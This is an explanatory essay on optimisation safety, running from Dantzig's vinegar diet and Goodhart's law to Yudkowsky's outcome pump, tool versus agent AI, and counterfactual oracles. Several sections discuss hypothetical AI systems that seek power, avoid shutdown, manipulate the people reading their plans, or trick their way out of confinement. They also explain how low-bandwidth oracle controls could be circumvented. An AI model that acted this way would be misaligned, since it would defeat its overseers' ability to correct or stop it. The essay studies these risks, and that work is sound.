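# Delegating hard search problems to powerful optimisers: wrong inputs, careful specification and the case for not building them

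## What is handed to an optimiser, and how the inputs can be wrong

Optimisation means searching the many possible answers to a problem for one that scores well under a stated rule. An optimiser is any system that does this, such as the program that plans a delivery company's routes or the training process that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. People have used machines this way since the late 1940s, mostly with good results. But the machine works from a description of the problem, and if that description is wrong, it can return an answer that scores very well but that nobody should use. Researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm) take this seriously because searches keep getting more powerful, while people make about as many mistakes in describing problems as they always have.

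### The four inputs

The description given to an optimiser has four parts. The candidates are the answers it may consider, and the objective is the rule that scores them. Most problems also have constraints, which are conditions a candidate must meet whatever its score. Finally, the optimiser needs data about the world (prices, distances, the water content of a cucumber) to compute scores and test constraints. *When can optimization be done safely*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a coarser division into an optimisation process, a metric and a domain of candidates, which includes the constraints in the domain and the data in the metric. The finer division is more useful for tracing mistakes, because people make different kinds of mistakes with data than with constraints.

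The mathematician George Dantzig left a worked example with all four inputs and several mistakes. In 1947, while advising the US Air Force, he formulated linear programming and invented the simplex method, a procedure for solving linear programs. In *George Dantzig*, an interview for the operations research society INFORMS, he described a linear program as "a system of linear inequalities, plus a linear form to be optimized". The inequalities are the constraints and the linear form is the objective. "Linear" means that every quantity counts in strict proportion, so the five-hundredth helping of a food adds exactly as much to the score as the first.

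Explicit objectives were new at the time. Wartime planners had chosen between plans by ground rules, and Dantzig's example of such a rule was to ask General Arnold which alternative he preferred. Dantzig replaced the rules with a single function to maximise. This made large plans computable, but it also changed when people exercised judgement. A general consulted halfway through planning could object to a silly plan before it was carried out, whereas with an objective function, somebody has to express that judgement as numbers at the start, and the plan is then calculated from them.

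### Why people delegate the search

Good candidates are rare, and that is what makes a search hard. Albers, Reid and Dantzig (1986), in *An Interview with George B. Dantzig*, give the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are 70 factorial ways to do it, a number of about 100 digits:

$$70! \approx 1.2 \times 10^{100}$$

Dantzig estimated that an Earth filled with fast computers, all running since the Big Bang, could not have examined every assignment. The simplex method finds the best one in a split second. It treats the permitted solutions as a many-sided solid, starts at one corner, and keeps moving along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better score until there is none. Because the problem is linear, that last corner has the best score overall, so the method can ignore nearly all the candidates.

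Checking a finished assignment is far less work than finding a good one. A clerk can confirm in minutes that every man has a job and every job has a man, then add up the 70 scores. Confirming that no better assignment exists takes more work, though for linear programs a related calculation, called the dual, gives an upper limit on the best possible score. This gap between finding and checking is the main reason to delegate. *When can optimization be done safely* observes that for many problems, a programmer would struggle to write down a solution but can easily write down a measure of how good a solution is.

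These checks, however, only compare the answer with the written inputs. They don't show whether the answer is what anyone wanted, a problem Dantzig encountered when he went on a diet.

### Dantzig's diet

The first practical test of the simplex method was a diet problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked how cheaply a person could meet nine nutritional standards from a list of 77 foods, and by ingenious trial and error he found a diet costing $39.93 a year. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that nine clerks with desk calculators used the simplex method to solve the problem in the autumn of 1947. They took about 120 man-days to find the true minimum, $39.69.

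In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer choose his meals. The candidates were all combinations of more than 500 foods. The constraints were the nutritional requirements and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Cost no longer mattered to him, so he needed a new objective. The trouble with a diet, he reasoned, is hunger, so the program should maximise the feeling of being full. No table of foods lists that, and after much thought he settled on the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. In modern notation the program was roughly

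$$\text{maximise } \sum_j (1-w_j)\,x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j k_j x_j \le 1500, \quad \sum_j a_{ij}x_j \ge b_i, \quad x_j \ge 0$$

where *x* is the weight of each food eaten in a day, *w* the share of it that is water, *k* its calories per unit of weight, *a* its content of each nutrient and *b* the daily requirement for that nutrient.

The first menu looked odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig traced the vinegar to an error in his data. His source listed it as a weak acid with a water content of zero, but vinegar is roughly 95 per cent water, so every gallon scored about twenty times what it should have. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it from the list.

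The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four into a cup of hot water, tasted pure brine and spat it out. He rang his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that none was necessary because most people had enough sense. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The third menu called for two pounds of bran, and when he capped that, the computer replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife, Anne, who had been doing the cooking, then told him that she had found some good ideas in the computer's menus and would put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

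The quantities are uncertain. In the INFORMS interview Dantzig remembered "a couple of gallons" of vinegar and a limit of two cubes. The smaller amount of vinegar is more plausible, because at about 20 calories per 100 grams, two gallons contains roughly 1,500 calories. 500 gallons would have met the calorie limit only if the calorie figure for vinegar had also been badly wrong.

Arithmetic also suggests that the later menus had more in common than Dantzig's repairs imply. With calories capped, the objective favoured foods with a lot of dry weight per calorie. That explains both the bouillon, since salt is dry and has no calories, and the bran, which is dry and largely indigestible. A salt limit was missing, but the objective would have kept favouring dense, dry, barely digestible foods, whatever Dantzig removed next. The linear form made this worse because it cannot express that some amount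 of a food is enough. An optimal solution to a linear program also typically contains only about as many foods as there are constraints, so the answer is normally a few foods in huge amounts.

### The kinds of incorrect input

The vinegar error was a single wrong entry in data on 500 foods, and the search was close to certain to land on it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when an analyst picks the option with the highest of several honest but imprecise estimates, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because a high estimate is partly a sign of a lucky error. Their illustration, which the entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options whose true value is zero and whose estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With 500 such options, the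 average is about 3.0. A wider search finds larger errors, and it favours those that make an option look better than it is. If the table had listed some nourishing food as pure water, the program would have left it off the menu, and Dantzig would never have noticed.

Small errors can also matter. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 linear programs from a well-known public collection and found that a slight change in the data could make an optimal answer severely violate its constraints. They then computed answers designed to withstand such changes, and these scored almost as well as the originals. This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to specify problems carefully, and it fits Dantzig's opinion that the most invalid criticism of optimisation is that nobody knows the exact input data. However,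 the technique only protects against errors in the numbers an analyst has written down, so it would not have supplied the missing row for salt.

A missing constraint is the hardest fault to check for because there is nothing written down to inspect. The doctor knew that too much salt is dangerous, but nobody had written it down because it was obvious. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) likewise warns against omitting points that seem too obvious to state. In AI safety, the result is usually called a negative side effect, which *Consequences of Misaligned AI* attributes to designers leaving out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to be important. Listing too many candidates amounts to the same fault, since Dantzig could have kept vinegar on the list with an upper limit of zero and had the same effect as removing it.

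The objective can be wrong too. Dry weight was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something Dantzig could not measure. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes) and the revealed specification (what the system is then seen to do). Dantzig wanted to lose weight without feeling hungry, wrote an objective that summed dry weights, and got a bathtub of vinegar. Rudner and Toner argue that machine learning designers have to use proxies because most interesting tasks have no exact formula. An objective can also have its sign reversed. If Dantzig had typed his subtraction backwards, the simplex method would have run just as smoothly and returned the diet with the least dry weight that still met the nutritional requirements.

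Finally, the inputs may describe the surroundings incorrectly. The diet example has this fault only slightly. Its nutritional requirements were adequate for people who taste their food before finishing it, but the program left tasting out. The fault matters much more for a system that acts directly on computers, because it also relies on a description of its own situation, such as whether the machines it can reach are real or mock-ups and which of them are off limits. If the operators get that description wrong, the outcome can be a disaster even when the objective and every listed constraint are exactly as intended.

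### Faithful and unfaithful optimisers

In all these cases the optimiser correctly solved the problem it was given. The best answer for the inputs Dantzig had typed in did include 200 bouillon cubes, and he could have verified this with pencil and paper. A different worry is that an optimiser might pursue something other than its inputs. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, imagines an "Oracle", a powerful but untrustworthy system that accepts an objective *f* but may be optimising for another objective, *f′*. The simplex method has no *f′*, as anyone can see by reading its few steps. We can't be sure of this for a neural network, because training might produce what *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* calls a mesa-optimiser, a learned algorithm that itself performs optimisation and whose objective may differ from the one its trainers used.

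The two failures need different remedies, because better tables would have fixed the vinegar problem but would not fix an Oracle with its own agenda. The failures can occur together, and they can look alike from outside, since in both cases somebody asks for one thing and gets another. There are also other ways to cause harm. Rudner and Toner point out that even a perfectly specified system causes harm if its designer intends it to.

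### Why the vinegar did no damage

Two hundred bouillon cubes contain several hundred grams of salt, which is a fatal dose. Nobody was harmed, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the inputs. The output was a shopping list that Dantzig could read in seconds and judge from ordinary experience of food. There was also a telephone call to Anne before any answer became dinner. When he did try part of an answer, he started with four cubes and could spit them out. Running the program again took little effort, since it was easy, he told INFORMS, to drop a food or limit its quantity. It probably helped that he would have to eat the result himself. A sceptical colleague, Ray Fulkerson, had objected that modellers normally solve such problems for other people to follow.

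Errors in the inputs can go unnoticed when people can't judge the answer, even for diets. Conversable Economist quotes Stigler's caveat that the body needs about thirteen minerals and perhaps half as many vitamins, besides nutrients that nobody had yet discovered. His model had only nine standards, so a menu that met them all but lacked another essential nutrient would have seemed fine at first and made people ill over months. Rudner and Toner consider slow, hidden faults like this the serious ones, because engineers usually catch absurd ones before release. One of their examples is a tool Amazon used to rate job applicants. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and engineers took several months to discover that it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's".

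When a system carries out its choices automatically, nobody checks them first. Operators have good reason to allow this, since a person who approves every step is slow, and some systems make far too many choices for anyone to review. A social network's ranking software, for example, picks what each user sees next without human approval. Rudner and Toner describe how such software, with user engagement as its objective, appears to have learned to serve extremist material to the people who found it engaging.

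Dantzig relied on reruns to correct his diet, and irreversible effects rule out reruns. He found the four faults one at a time. The problem with bouillon appeared only after he had fixed the one with vinegar, and the problem with bran only after he had fixed the one with bouillon. He had no way of knowing how many more there were. This kind of trial and error works as long as every trial is survivable.

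*When can optimization be done safely* compares using an optimiser to paying people for results. Citing the economist Robin Hanson, it notes that paying for results is less useful when the employer can watch the workers and already knows what they should do, and argues that it is then better to just tell them to do it. So people have most reason to hand over an objective when they know least about what a good answer looks like, which is also when they are badly placed to spot a bad one.

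### Goodhart's law

A proxy tends to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing about monetary policy, and according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), he noticed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" and Marilyn Strathern with popularising that version.

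Many illustrations of Goodhart's law involve people who respond to an incentive, as when a government pays for dead cobras and some citizens start breeding cobras. Dantzig's diet shows that the law can also hold when nobody is gaming the measure. Dry weight is probably a fair guide to fullness among the meals that people ordinarily eat, but the search selected quantities far outside that range, where the guide was useless. The law does not always hold, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that heavy optimisation can leave the true goal still improving or can drive it to its minimum, depending on how the errors in the proxy are distributed.

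### Four answers

Four answers to these problems are in dispute. The most conservative is to specify the inputs carefully. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, another LessWrong essay, advises users to work out what a safe candidate would be and exclude the rest, if possible before the search begins. For example, a thermostat's options need not include lighting a small fire. Modern diet models include such exclusions, and the one in AMPL's *Diet lecture* has a lower and an upper limit for every food. The objection, as with the salt, is that somebody has to think of each exclusion in advance.

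Others propose searching less hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that further optimisation becomes harmful when extreme errors in a proxy are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, which suggests stopping early. If Dantzig had asked for any reasonably filling menu, he would have had a fair chance of getting one without the vinegar. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project on agents that do not maximise an objective at all. But a weaker search may miss the rare good candidates that people wanted an optimiser to find.

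A third camp wants systems that do not treat a written score as final. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan describes how her field moved from writing objectives down to learning them from people and staying uncertain about them. Anne's approach was somewhat similar, because she treated the computer's menus as suggestions and kept her own idea of what George should eat. But learning can reintroduce the proxy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an AI system trained on human preferences in the usual way maximises a learned model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself.

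The remaining answer is not to build the optimiser, or at least not one so powerful that its first bad answer could leave no chance to try again. Advocates of this answer think that careful specification cannot be made reliable enough under those conditions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake, since they wrote for their own company, Mechanize, whose work critics say will destroy the world. They complain that the critics offer no standard argument that anyone could respond to.

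## Wishes and plans: thought experiments about unlimited search

Dantzig's computer could choose only the quantities of 500 foods. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that searches every physically possible future. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the most pessimistic people in AI safety, but his main example, the outcome pump, contains no AI. It is a time-travel device with no mind, so nobody can blame its results on malice or stupidity.

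### The outcome pump

A user describes an outcome, and the pump keeps sending time back to the start until that outcome occurs. For example, a user who asks for heads and then tosses a coin will see heads. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and if a user asks for something too improbable, it fails mechanically before the outcome occurs.

Users can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, a fair coin will land tails 99 times out of 100. In general,

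$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,(1-r(x))}{\sum_y p(y)\,(1-r(y))}$$

where *p* is the base distribution (how likely each outcome is with the pump switched off), *r* is the chance of a reset and *q* is how likely each outcome is with the pump running.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is inside. The pump doesn't accept English, but it has 3D scanners. The user holds up a photograph so that the software can pick out the mother's body, and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, which destroys the building and hurls her body into the air and rapidly away from the centre.

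The pump has a safety feature called the Regret Button. Pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset, so the pump should avoid any future that would upset the user enough to press it. But if a burning beam kills the user as they reach for the button, the button doesn't trigger a reset because the user never presses it.

Distance from the building is a proxy, like dry weight in Dantzig's diet. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how steeply the user rewards distance, but a steeper reward makes the search harder and the same proxy more dangerous. Suppose that, without the pump, there is a one-in-ten chance that a fire crew carries the mother 50 metres away and a one-in-a-million chance that a fatal explosion throws her 500 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset rises in proportion to distance, the explosion becomes ten times more likely relative to the rescue, but the rescue is still 10,000 times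 as likely as the explosion. If it rises with the sixth power of distance, the explosion becomes a million times more likely relative to the rescue, which makes it ten times as likely as the rescue.

### Why more conditions don't help

In Yudkowsky's next version, the user tries the obvious repair of forbidding explosions, but the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He then parodies a wish drafted by lawyers, which also rules out the walls crumbling, since she would then no longer be inside a building, and somebody carrying out her body after the fire.

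The list never seems to end because each added condition records in advance one judgement that people would otherwise make while considering a plan. Nobody's brain stores the statement that it is a bad idea to blow up a building with one's mother in it. People look ahead, see that she would die and drop the plan, usually before they are aware of having considered it. A complete list would therefore need an entry for every possible course of events. Yudkowsky compares writing such a list to programming a chess computer by writing down a move for every position.

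He also gives an example from biology. Some early biologists thought that if selection favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had only thought of solutions they would have chosen themselves.

Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The user wanted the mother alive, healthy and not traumatised. They would let the family dog die to save her, though they would rather not, and they would not trade another person's life for hers. He thinks all these judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce them, but that the program would be long. Nobody can tell beforehand which part of it a particular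 wish will need.

This conclusion applies to very powerful searches. Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, and Dantzig's program, which could only print a menu, was safe after a few corrections. The pump is closer to what Yudkowsky elsewhere calls an omnipotence test, a check of whether a design would stay safe if the system could do anything. Another exception is a genie that already shares the user's values. The wish can then be very short ("do what I should wish for"), because the genie already contains the long program.

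### What the essay claims about AI

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as evidence that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex those values are. Their complexity matters for AI, he argued, because it determines how much somebody has to get a system to want, whereas a superintelligence could work out what people value whether or not it shared those values.

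The misreading is understandable. *value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling, applies the outcome pump to AI and warns that a mind with a different architecture "wouldn't know what not to do", such as putting squid or Toyotas in a cake. This warning is about knowledge, and a modern chatbot does know not to add a Toyota.

Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, made a better version of the criticism in October 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as sensibly as most people, and that programmers could consult its judgements. If so, they would no longer need to write down the long list of conditions themselves, which would remove much of the difficulty of describing values. They would still have to make a powerful search act on those judgements, and the judgements would have to stay reliable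 when the search looked for plans that GPT-4 would wrongly approve.

### Asking for an answer instead of an act

The pump acts on the world directly. It might seem safer to ask a powerful optimiser for information and let people act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this idea in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguished four kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands. A tool is meant to be like ordinary software, with no goals of its own.

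Bostrom thought an oracle would be easier to confine than a genie, because it needs only a narrow channel to the outside. Otherwise he found the two quite similar, since an oracle can supply the instructions for anything a genie might do, and a builder could make a genie describe the expected result and wait for approval. He was more doubtful about tools. A program that searches widely for solutions can return one that nobody intended, even if it has no goals. In one of his examples, an evolutionary search was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers.

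The best-known case for tools came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that became MIRI, he distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, with its likely effects and some alternatives, in a form people can understand. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it finds the fastest route and shows it on a screen, but does not take control of the car. Karnofsky thought that developers would naturally build advanced AI this way, and that MIRI's warnings had overlooked the possibility.

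Yudkowsky replied the next month that people can check a route because they already understand driving. A plan to cure a disease with a new molecule might have millions of effects, and the program would have to choose which ones to display. To choose well, it would need to know which effects people care about. Summarising the plan would therefore require the same morality that the program lacks. If the program chose plans by whether people approved of them, it might find what the philosopher Stuart Armstrong calls siren worlds, futures that look attractive on inspection but are terrible.

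The writer Gwern Branwen made an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen accepts that a tool might be safe but doubts that people would leave it as a tool. Having a person read every recommendation is slow, and a system that can run its own experiments and decide where to spend computing time will probably learn more. Companies that use tools will therefore be under pressure to turn them into agents.

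### Instrumental convergence

These replies explain how a displayed plan could be bad by accident. The more alarming claim is that plans for very different goals tend to be bad in the same way. Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same means serve many goals. Steve Omohundro described several such means in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's intelligence and technology, and acquiring resources. Neither a system meant to make paperclips nor one meant to cure malaria can do its job after somebody switches it off.

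A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any instinct for survival. Suppose a system can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes are scored at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so a system that picks the best will stay on nine times out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Rohin Shah, proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

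The calculation treats goals as if they were chosen at random, but neither people nor training selects them that way. It also assumes that the system finds the best choice. And keeping options open is very different from harming anyone. The result makes power-seeking a reasonable default expectation for a strong optimiser with an arbitrary goal, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that developers have trained for a particular job.

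Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a story he wrote in 2002 and 2003, which he describes in a dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). A man travels back in time in a universe that permits only consistent histories, so every event has to fit together to send him back again. The people who built the time machine die, because if they were alive they would have stopped him or closed the loop. No mind planned their deaths, but the rules permitted no history in which they lived to interfere.

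### The argument that the search itself is dangerous

The 2021 dialogues contain the fullest version of Yudkowsky's case against asking only for plans. He asked readers not to call it his main argument, since he was answering Ngo's particular questions.

The problem starts with the difficulty of the task. It is easy to write a safe program that prints a useless plan for saving the world, and Yudkowsky gives the example of one that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" People would need a powerful optimiser for goals they have no idea how to reach. His usual example is an AI that designs microscopic machines, which he thinks might be powerful enough to stop other developers from building a lethal AI.

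To find a plan like that, a system has to consider possible actions, predict what each would lead to and score the results. In symbols, it looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; S(R(a))$$

where *a* is a plan, *R(a)* the predicted result and *S* the score. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism, a term he borrows from moral philosophy for any process that selects actions by their consequences. A cat hunting a mouse does a little of it, and so does the pump.

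Instrumental convergence then applies to the plans themselves. If a plan that disables the operators would produce more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a thorough enough search will find the plan. It can do so without hostility or even a concept of an operator. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for the danger in an AI's personality or drives.

Who carries out the plan therefore matters little. Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans for people to read, and Yudkowsky asked what difference that would make. If a system designs a DNA sequence that builds something lethal, the result is the same whether the system sends the sequence to a laboratory or a person reads it and then sends it. Reading the plan helps only if the reader can tell what it will do, and if people could fully understand a plan, they might have thought of it themselves.

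Ngo then proposed a planner that works on hypothetical situations. It would need to reason about consequences, but it would not choose its outputs to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but said that if somebody entered the actual world as the hypothetical, it would become the dangerous system without any internal change. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, pointed out that describing a plan still differs from executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference and said that one line of code would remove it.

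### Optimality is the tiger

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story published under the name Veedrac, shows how little code that might take. In it, somebody has built a language model that is extremely good at producing useful text. The model has no goals and no memory between questions, and each answer takes only a short calculation. Its owner has read the warnings about agents and believes that this design avoids the dangers they describe.

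The owner asks the language model how to get a large number of paperclips quickly. Ordinary answers, such as buying them from a shop, don't produce enough. A better answer is a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. The model writes this program because it answers the question well, and the owner runs it. Together, the program and the model form an agent that pursues paperclips with all the model's skill.

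In this story the agent is a consequence of optimising, which explains the title. Even if people make sure that a system isn't an agent, a good enough search can still produce one, since building an agent is often an effective way to get something done. The owner could have avoided the mistake of running code without understanding it. But programmers who use language models often do this, and the model was useful to the owner precisely because its answers were better than the owner's own.

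The story depends on the model giving the most effective answer to the literal question. A model that has learned to predict what a helpful person would write might recommend a wholesaler. Veedrac's model has somehow become good at finding effective answers without learning which ones people would object to. Yudkowsky's critics disagree with him mainly about whether training tends to produce that combination.

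### Objections from Ngo and Shah

Ngo argued that a capable search could be limited in scope. People acquired their ambitions in environments where they had to survive all day and compete with each other, but an AI might train only on scientific problems that take a few hours. It could then be excellent at interpreting data and still lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember. Yudkowsky thought such limits were worth using but doubted they would hold. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) that had coped with about 4,000.

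The two agreed that somebody could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that posed no threat, but Yudkowsky objected that he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world. In a later dialogue (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2021), Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for his Alignment Newsletter, suggested some tasks that seemed both safe and useful. An AI could label the parts of a neural network in words that people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or look for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky answered that this kind of help might reveal that a system was planning to kill people but would not provide a way to stop it from making such plans. His argument therefore depends on a judgement about how much help humanity needs, and someone who thinks modest help would be enough can accept most of its steps but reject its conclusion.

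Humans are another difficulty for the argument. They search for plans constantly, and very few of them try to take over anything. Someone who wants a sandwich will usually settle for the nearest shop. Ngo suggested that people's goals come from emotions and rewards that evolution gave them, and that a system without these might reason just as well and be much safer. He also thought the many oddities and inconsistencies of human planners made it more likely that AI systems near the human level would have some too. Yudkowsky replied that humans are "broken things" and that the oddities start to fade in the most capable people, such as the mathematician John von Neumann. Humans show that good planning is compatible with limited ambition, but they are weak evidence about a system that could outplan everyone else, because no single human can do that.

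Ngo also asked whether training could make a system spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent would be lethal in a system that designs microscopic machines, and that the effort would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about killing its operators. This seems right for a system far more capable than the people checking it. A system only slightly more capable might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that those people would notice.

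Shah accepted that plans for very ambitious goals require reasoning about consequences, but he argued that such reasoning is frightening only when it aims at a bad goal. He had at first taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan for building microscopic machines was dangerous, whoever wrote it, which seemed plainly false if the planner meant well. He later concluded that Yudkowsky was making a narrower claim, that reading a plan gives no extra protection if a badly aimed superintelligence has chosen it to be convincing. That version is more plausible, but it rests on the premise that developers will fail to aim the search well, as well as on the search itself.

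Yudkowsky does hold that premise. He expects a system's skill at planning to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous ones, but not its corrigibility, meaning its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares argued that training constantly reinforces effective planning because every task rewards it, while few tasks depend on the exact values that people want a system to have. MIRI had also tried and failed to design an ideal decision-maker that would accept being shut down without trying to cause or prevent it. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in the text that language models learn from, and that training on human feedback is not far removed from those values.

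Shah's most important objection was to Yudkowsky's confidence. He usually agreed that a guarantee of safety would require a solution to each problem Yudkowsky raised, but he didn't agree that people are almost certainly dead without one. Asking a system to write plans instead of executing them means that it needs to be cleverer before it can cause a catastrophe, and people might get the help they need before it is that clever. Shah stressed that he wasn't calling these methods safe, only denying that they were overwhelmingly likely to fail.

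Arithmetic can support either side. If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 41 per cent, which is terrible but well short of certain. If survival requires five safeguards to work, and each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 97 per cent. Yudkowsky reasons in the second way. He compares AI to a rocket, which explodes unless engineers get every part right, and notes that surprises in rocketry are rarely good. The comparison assumes that AI is like a rocket in this respect, which Shah doubts. Shah offered to bet that researchers would not grow more pessimistic as their ideas failed, but the bet was impossible to settle because the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone.

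### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a case similar to Ngo's hypothetical planner, but more precise. They assume, pessimistically, that at least one of the answers an oracle could give would persuade or trick people into releasing it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Any oracle clever enough to find that answer would give it. They then look for a reward that removes this incentive.

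Their solution is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an erasure, which means the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened in the world and gives the reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle has no information about which case it is in when it answers. Manipulating a reader does not increase its reward, because it is rewarded only when there is no reader.

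For a numerical question, let *F* be the true value, *o* the oracle's answer and *I* a marker that equals 1 if there is an erasure *E* and 0 if there isn't. One suitable reward is

$$R = -I\,(F-o)^2$$

The average of the squared error is smallest when *o* equals the average value of *F*, so the best answer is

$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

which is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer. Because nobody reads it, the answer can't influence *F*, and the oracle has no way to make its own prediction come true.

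Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company had a fixed profit if the network's prediction stayed hidden. If the public saw the prediction, the profit became 70 per cent of that fixed amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. An ordinary oracle, which is rewarded for being right in public, could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because the prediction would have raised the profit to that amount. This is a mild form of the manipulation that the design prevents.

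The experiment also shows the main drawback, which is that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. It is therefore misleading whenever reading it changes the result. This is a serious restriction because people usually ask for predictions in order to act on them. If a government asked how many people would die in an epidemic and then acted on the answer, the answer would no longer be a forecast of what would happen.

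The design also works only for questions whose answers a machine can mark. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to test it whenever an erasure occurs, and the automatic process must record the result correctly. They must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence of an oracle's answer on the outcome. Plans for very hard goals fit the design particularly badly, because the only sure way to mark such a plan is to carry it out, and in an erasure nobody would have read it.

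Even when the design works, it removes only one motive for harm. A true answer can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. The design also requires that the marking process resist tampering and that the oracle actually maximise the reward its designers wrote, which Fischer's untrustworthy Oracle might not do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a second design for questions whose answers people need to use, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of safe answers. A single yes or no can't persuade anyone of much. But designers can't safely get longer answers by combining several oracles. If 5-bit messages are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits, two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but together they might send a message that neither could have sent alone.

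### What language models suggest

Parts of this argument are mathematical, such as the claim that staying switched on helps achieve most randomly chosen goals. The empirical parts are the claims that systems good enough for hard tasks will plan in a general way, that training will aim that planning badly, that people will turn tools into agents, and that trained systems will resist shutdown or seek power. Language models provide evidence on each of these empirical claims, although no language model yet has anything like the pump's reach.

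Current chatbots are reassuring about ordinary wishes. If a user asks one how to get somebody out of a burning building, it will say to call the fire brigade, because it has learned from text what people mean by such requests. This supports Shah's point that training transmits a good deal about human values. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with options that no person has ever had, which are the cases that worry Yudkowsky.

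The evidence on planning is mixed. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that developers would not reach general AI just by adding layers to models like GPT-3, which he saw as collections of shallow patterns. He expected the danger to come from systems with a dial that makes them search harder, which GPT-3 didn't have. Language models have since become much more capable than this view suggested, which favours Ngo. But in late 2024 developers began to release "reasoning" models, trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Many have a setting for how much work to do, so language models now have a kind of dial.

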